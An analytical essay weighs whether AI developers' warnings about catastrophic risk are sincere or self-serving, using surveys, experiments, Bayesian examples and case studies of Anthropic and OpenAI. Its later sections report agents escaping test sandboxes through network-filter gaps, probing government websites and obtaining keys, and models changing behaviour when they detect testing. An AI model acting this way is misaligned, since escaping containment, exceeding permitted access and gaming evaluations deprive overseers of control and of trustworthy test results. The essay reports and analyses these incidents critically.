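General Electric had a commercial reason to tell Congress in the 1950s how much damage a reactor accident might do, but its warning was still reasonable. An AI developer's warning may also be both self-interested and reasonable. Outsiders can't see what the developer's leaders believe and usually can't examine its unreleased models, so they have to judge the warning by who gives it, what the developer loses by giving it and what the developer does afterwards.

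### The charge that warnings are marketing

Gary Marcus thought that developers talked about a slowdown in June 2026 to calm public anger about AI before selling shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also points to the timing. On June 4, days after confidentially filing for its IPO, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. The timing is weak evidence of a financial motive, because Anthropic has warned so often that one of its warnings could easily have fallen near the filing by chance.

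Other critics think the warnings make the product look impressive. The computer scientist Cal Newport suggested that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing, according to West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* also quotes her prediction that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Dresser had a reason to criticise Anthropic because she was competing with it for customers, but she would probably have copied its message if fear obviously sold more software.

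In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI developers with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead say their products might wipe out civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the makers can control such powerful systems.

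When reactor companies wanted Congress to limit their liability through the Price-Anderson Act, they stressed how large an accident could be, although they also called it unlikely. This contradicts Kayser-Bril's claim that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, but it supports Kayser-Bril's suspicion that an industry can profit from talk of catastrophe.

The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called Amodei a "doomer" who kept working on human-level AI anyway. LeCun wrote that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or "deluded" about the technology's dangers and convinced that only he was enlightened enough to have it. After Anthropic reported a largely automated cyberattack, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models,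 according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

Dishonesty and delusion are different accusations, because a dishonest developer knows the danger is exaggerated, while a deluded one sincerely believes a false warning. LeCun left out a third explanation, that a developer may expect others to build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon attributed this to a belief that no rival would act as responsibly. That belief explains how someone can both fear AI and build it, but anyone who wants to build AI also has a motive to believe it.

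Some of the leaders warned about AI before they had an AI company to promote. Platformer notes that Musk said "We are summoning the demon" in 2014. In early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Neither can have invented the danger to sell shares in 2026. They might still have stopped talking about the danger if the warnings had hurt their business, or exaggerated it once the warnings helped.

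Many scientists without a stake in the developers are worried too. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was about this happening because people lose control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total, and the answers evidently depend on the wording. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but its percentages don't reliably measure how large the danger is.

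If the warnings are marketing, they may also have lost Anthropic business. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including those who worked for American companies. Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later. The government lifted the last restrictions within three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials were worried about security, and Anthropic had spent months publicising how well its models could hack. But the government might have acted anyway, so it is unclear how much of the lost business the warnings caused.

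The Pentagon dispute is weaker support for this reply. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that several defence contractors began moving to other AI suppliers, but they did so because Anthropic refused certain military uses, not because of a warning.

Platformer cites a survey in which most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would do people more harm than good. These opinions would be a bad result for an ordinary advertising campaign, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which may buy a product that voters dislike.

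### The charge that warnings distract from present harms

A sincere and correct warning could still do harm by drawing attention away from something more urgent. The Star reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. One reason AI companies warn about their own products, according to The Wire Science, is that they sacrifice much less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they already do.

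In 2023 the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as 10,000 certain deaths. This argument is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it does not show that people can do so without neglecting other problems.

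Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

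Reading about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about it rated AI's ability to cause present harms 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. This fits the argument in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that one fear about AI tends to reinforce another. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

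One result did suggest that the extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered people's ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.29, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

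The experiments measured ordinary readers' opinions just after they had read a few headlines. They can't rule out Kayser-Bril's version of the charge, that the warnings distract politicians, who can work on only a few laws at a time. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that American developers had accepted. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later. The order of events doesn't prove that the statement changed her mind, and the EU still passed the Act in 2024, including provisions on discrimination and deepfakes.

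Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to get the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Defenders of the developers can say that extinction does not seem to crowd out other worries, while critics can say that a company that feared regulation would want newspapers to print the message that moves voters least.

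Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also bear on the charge that warnings are marketing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Warnings can therefore make AI seem more powerful in at least one respect. This may not increase sales, since a customer who thinks AI could destroy humanity need not think that it writes better software. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing customers the same product with and without a warning from its maker and asking what they would pay.

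### How far a warning should change one's mind

In July 2025 Amodei angrily denied a version of the self-interest charge that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had made, according to Fortune (2025). The denial is almost worthless as evidence, because Amodei would have made it whether or not the charge was true. Likewise, under Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs, the strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more often developers would warn when a danger is real than when it isn't.

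Suppose 1,000 developers each have a new model, and 200 of these models (20%) could cause a major disaster without special precautions. Developers warn about 90% of the dangerous models, but also about 60% of the others, because warnings bring publicity or their leaders worry too easily. Then 180 developers with dangerous models warn, and so do 480 with safe ones. Someone who hears a warning should raise their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to only 27% (180/660).

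Suppose instead that a developer stops training for long enough to lose a lot of money. If 30% of developers with dangerous models and 3% of the others do this, 60 dangerous cases and 24 safe ones lead to a pause. The probability of danger after a pause is then 71% (60/84). The table adds some variations. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| What outsiders see | Chance of seeing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Probability of danger afterwards |
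|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| No warning | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| A costly pause | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| No costly pause | 70% | 97% | 15% |
| A pause that also brings useful publicity | 30% | 15% | 33% |

It is only mildly reassuring when a developer doesn't pause, because most developers in this example would keep going even if the danger were real. A pause also loses most of its value as evidence of danger if it is good for business.

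Repeated warnings add less evidence when developers don't decide independently whether to warn. If five developers did decide independently, and all five warned, the probability would rise to 65%. But if they all read the same essays and face the same incentives, the fifth warning adds almost nothing to the first. The chief executives who signed the extinction statement together are closer to the case of shared essays and incentives.

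### Four tests

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a useful framework for judging the developers. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. Spence's workers paid for their education up front, but CSET also counts promises that require no sacrifice at first but would be embarrassing to break, which it calls tying hands.

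The paper describes three other ways to make a signal costly. The sender accepts sunk costs from the start, such as building a test facility. Installment costs come later, such as years of inspections. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back, as when a company invests in models that are easier to understand and can then sell those models.

The paper caused trouble at OpenAI, because one of its authors, Helen Toner, was on the company's board when it appeared. It praised Anthropic for delaying its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similar product, and suggested that ChatGPT had encouraged a careless race. Altman argued with Toner about the paper and reportedly tried to force her off the board, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.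 OpenAI's leaders evidently thought that outsiders would pay attention to comparisons like the paper's.

CSET's framework deals mainly with cost, and a warning can be costly without being true. An outsider can ask four questions:

1. Does the warning cost the speaker anything?
2. Can outsiders check it?
3. Does the speaker's conduct match it?
4. Would the speaker say it anyway, even if the danger were not real?

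Developers' warnings are becoming harder to check. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to developers' voluntary promises, and rated the promises the weakest design. The ratings are one person's judgement. Independently of them, Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so even if a developer published all its test results, outsiders might not be able to rely on them.

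### Holding back Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card describing the abilities and testing of Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, says that Anthropic gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare before others developed similar models. A developer that sincerely feared a wave of hacking would restrict access in this way, and it would lose sales as a result.

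The commercial explanation is that Anthropic got enormous publicity and may have given up fewer sales than it seemed. Dresser accused Anthropic in the memo of failing to buy enough computing power. If that was true, Anthropic could not have offered a very large model to all its customers anyway. Dresser was not neutral, but Anthropic also lists a shortage of computing power as a risk in its prospectus. Customers were already using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by June 12, so Anthropic held back its most advanced technology for only about two months.

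Outsiders could check this warning better than they can check most warnings. Partners could use the model on their own software. Platformer reported that US officials had urged banks to test it too, and that British financial regulators were hurrying to assess the risks.

LeCun called the episode "BS from self-delusion", NewsX reports. He was replying to Aisle, an AI security company, which said that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis, according to Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. If Aisle was right, Anthropic had exaggerated its lead over others. But that would undermine Anthropic's advertising more than its warning, because attackers could already use the cheaper models, which would make the danger more widespread.

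LeCun's motives deserve the same scrutiny. When he accused Anthropic of trying to shut out open models, he worked for Meta, which gave many of its models away. He has kept to his position since leaving. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that when the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, he compared it to banning the printing press. He was defending access to the products of a company he often attacks, which suggests that he means what he says about openness.

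### OpenAI's pauses

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own rules required this. More than a year earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had promised safeguards during the development of any model that reached the critical level, even one it didn't plan to release. It kept that promise before it was certain that Astra had reached that level.

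Eleven days later, OpenAI gave details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is an installment cost because it continues for as long as OpenAI keeps monitoring.

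OpenAI stopped training again on September 25. Five days earlier, an agent assigned to look up information in a closed test environment had found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run, although it considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

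OpenAI had also just disclosed that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found keys to a Department of Education data service and others that reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

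A developer that sincerely thought its models were becoming hard to contain would pause, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to pause. Its agents had already attacked another company and tampered with OpenAI's own computers, so better security protected its property as well as the public. It was also preparing an IPO, and prosecutors and customers were watching. A developer that privately thought the danger exaggerated would have had similar reasons to pause, so a pause after an accident is weaker evidence of sincerity than one that nobody expected.

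OpenAI also gave up fairly little in the pauses compared with what it could have. Two weeks is between a third and a half of the usual gap between new models at the time. ChatGPT and the paid services for other companies kept running in September. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra on August 28, ten days after describing its slowdown. He also reports that Astra was on sale by September 9. By comparison, the biologists' pause of 1974 lasted seven months and covered every laboratory.

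Outsiders could confirm part of the story. The two federal agencies said they had found no sign of serious harm. Transluce, an independent evaluator, said separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. But no one outside OpenAI could watch the training stop, so the public had to take the company's word for the pause.

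OpenAI's lobbying fits its warnings less well. Platformer reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability for serious harm caused with its models, as long as it published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally. A company that expects to cause a disaster has the most to gain from such a law, as the reactor makers did in 1957. The lobbying is therefore consistent with sincere fear, but it is hard to reconcile with a wish for strict rules.

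### Anthropic's broken promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. The company removed the pledge in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. Many observers considered this a broken commitment, and some concluded that every developer's safety promises were worthless. Seven months later, The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) still mentioned the dropped pledge in its coverage of Coxon's resignation.

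A promise works as a signal only if whoever breaks it loses something significant. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion that month to $965 billion in May, so investors did not visibly punish the company. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, had resigned on February 9, writing of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Savine reports in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that three more of the company's senior safety staff left within days. The departures hurt a company that recruits partly through its reputation for safety, but they did not stop the change.

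Anthropic may have sincerely believed that stopping alone achieves little if less careful competitors carry on, or it may have found the promise commercially inconvenient. Savine quotes Amodei saying that month, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Either motive would lead Anthropic to drop the promise when its rivals were close behind. The motives would lead to different decisions if Anthropic were far ahead and found a danger it couldn't control, since a sincere developer would then have no good reason to continue.

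Anthropic did accept some costs later in the year. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and reported three cases in which its models had got out of test environments and reached real computers. 北京商报 reports that the company then paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. This took them away from building features that customers would pay for, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, acted after an accident.

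### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their abilities and limits. There was no penalty for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company, they looked for evidence, published by the company itself before the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised.

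The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The average score for protecting them was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company might have excellent security and sensibly refuse to describe it. But an outsider can't tell that company from one that did nothing, so the promise gives the public little reassurance.

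Large companies that sell AI to other businesses may have scored highly because their customers want test results and lists of limitations, whatever the companies believe about extinction. Sincerity is another possible explanation, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all warned of catastrophe and were in the top six. But so was Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement. All six were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

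### The researchers who spoke out

Jacob Coxon gave a different kind of warning in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He was 27, had spent three years training models at the two companies, and left the AI industry. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

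Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks, who was posting in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees worried more.

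State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) finds it implausible that the posts were a stunt before the IPO, as some people suspected, because banks selling shares do not want a senior scientist to announce that the company has no plan for its most serious risk. Anthropic also made no official response, which suggests that the posts had surprised it. The commercial explanation is that the attention supported Anthropic's image as the developer with the most conscientious staff. Coxon himself had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety.

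Coxon gave up a well-paid job about two months before the company went public, and probably any shares he had not yet earned, which counts in favor of believing him. Hubinger and Marks risked annoying their employer but kept their jobs. Both also work on safety, which gets more money and influence when people are afraid, although their statements could equally have damaged the company that pays them.

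It is harder to tell whether these researchers would have said the same thing anyway. Anthropic deliberately recruits people who worry about extinction, so agreement among three of its researchers about the danger is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. The same problem affects Marks's remark about senior staff, who may worry more because they know more, or because the company's first employees joined out of fear.

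Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, which most headlines left out. He was concerned about future systems that could improve themselves. His statement about current models makes him more believable, because someone who only wanted to cause alarm would have had no reason to make it.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Coxon's sacrifices are good evidence that he believes what he says, but they do not show that he is right. Nobody has data on whether superintelligent machines would kill their makers, so even a researcher who has seen unreleased models has to guess. In 1974, biologists gave up experiments because of a danger that turned out to be much smaller than they feared. DuPont stood to gain when it backed limits on CFCs, because it had substitutes to sell, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

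Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the probability of danger is 20% before any warning. One developer's leaders are perfectly honest but worry easily, so they would warn in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 70% of cases where it isn't. Their warning raises the probability to just 22%. Another developer cares only about publicity, but its partners can test its claims and would expose a false warning. It therefore warns in only 10% of cases where there is no danger, compared with 90% of cases where there is. Its warning raises the probability to 69%.

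Outsiders can check a claim that a model can find security holes, whatever the motives behind it. They have to rely much more on the speaker's honesty and judgement when the claim is that AI may cause human extinction, because they have no comparable way to check it.

Coxon did make one prediction with a date. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, it will be only slight evidence against him, because someone who gives such a scenario a 10% chance expects it not to happen nine times out of ten.
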